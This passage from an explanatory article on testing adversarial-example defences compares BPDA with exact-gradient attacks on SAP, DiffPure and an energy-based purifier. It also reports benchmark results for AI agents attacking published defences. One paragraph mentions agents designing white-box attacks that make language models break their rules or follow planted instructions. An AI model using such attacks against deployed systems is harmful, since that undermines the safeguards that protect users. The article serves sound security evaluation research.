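Exact gradients took 18 minutes per image, compared with 23 for the adjoint method. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, attacks using them reduced accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with 40.9% and 44.4% in DiffPure's original evaluation.

BPDA broke SAP after gradients computed through the defence had failed. Against DiffPure, however, BPDA achieved little and exact gradients did far more damage. DiffPure weakens BPDA by changing the image substantially, but exact gradients work better on it than on SAP because its noise, unlike SAP's pruning, does not depend on the image. A tester who knew only the SAP result would have tried BPDA on DiffPure and concluded that the defence was strong.

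Unlike SAP, DiffPure kept much of its accuracy under the better attack, but 41.8% is again only an upper limit. *ADBM* (2024) found that even some earlier attacks with full gradients were too weak, and stresses that attacks need enough steps and samples. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the reputation of diffusion defences to inaccurate gradients and scoring on a single run. They report that the defences' robustness collapses once attackers can resubmit images.

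One result in the MEFA paper also calls for the same caution as the 2018 attack on SAP. The paper tested a defence that cleans an image in 1,500 small steps down the slope of a learned energy function. The original evaluation with BPDA left 54.9% accuracy. Exact gradients left 6.1%, but on a newly trained copy with smooth activation functions. The original network, which is not smooth, kept 53.5%.

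This is because each cleaning step uses the slope of the energy, so the attacker needs to know how that slope changes. The original network's energy is made of linear pieces, each with a constant slope. Within a piece, the slope's derivative is therefore zero, and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. Computing the exact gradient can thus fail to help the attacker. The 6.1% applies only to the smooth copy for now. The copy may share the original's weaknesses, which a tester could check by trying the copy's adversarial examples on the original.

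### Can AI agents do the testing?

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can now do so. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its normal accuracy.

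In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 published defences, about 21%. In the July conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for an ensemble of agents. The ensemble broke 87% of the course exercises, so the agents could attack many defences in tidy code but struggled with researchers' original programs.

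No agent could be expected to reach 100%, because some defences in the benchmark have real robustness. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, for instance, keeps more than half of its normal accuracy under attack at the usual perturbation limit.

In the March results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to classify images in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and carried out a working one-step attack on 13. At the first stage, the agent sometimes discarded a correct program because its outputs did not exactly match the reference, although such mismatches are normal for a random defence. When gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right remedy, which was the step needed to break SAP.

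These figures are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer agents probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new white-box attacks on language models. Their attacks beat more than 30 existing methods at making a model break its rules or follow planted instructions. Language models are a different kind of target from image classifiers, but the result shows that agents can now improve on attacks that people designed, as well as repeat them.

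Agents can run most of the eight steps cheaply. In the March tests, the attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A program can verify that an altered image stays within the perturbation budget and fools the classifier it was given. Verifying that this classifier matches the published defence is much harder. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so an agent's success is not conclusive evidence against the original. SAP is on their list of defences. Four entries in the results are labelled only with the name of the 2018 critique's code, and if SAP is one of them, the agents may have attacked the weakened copy.
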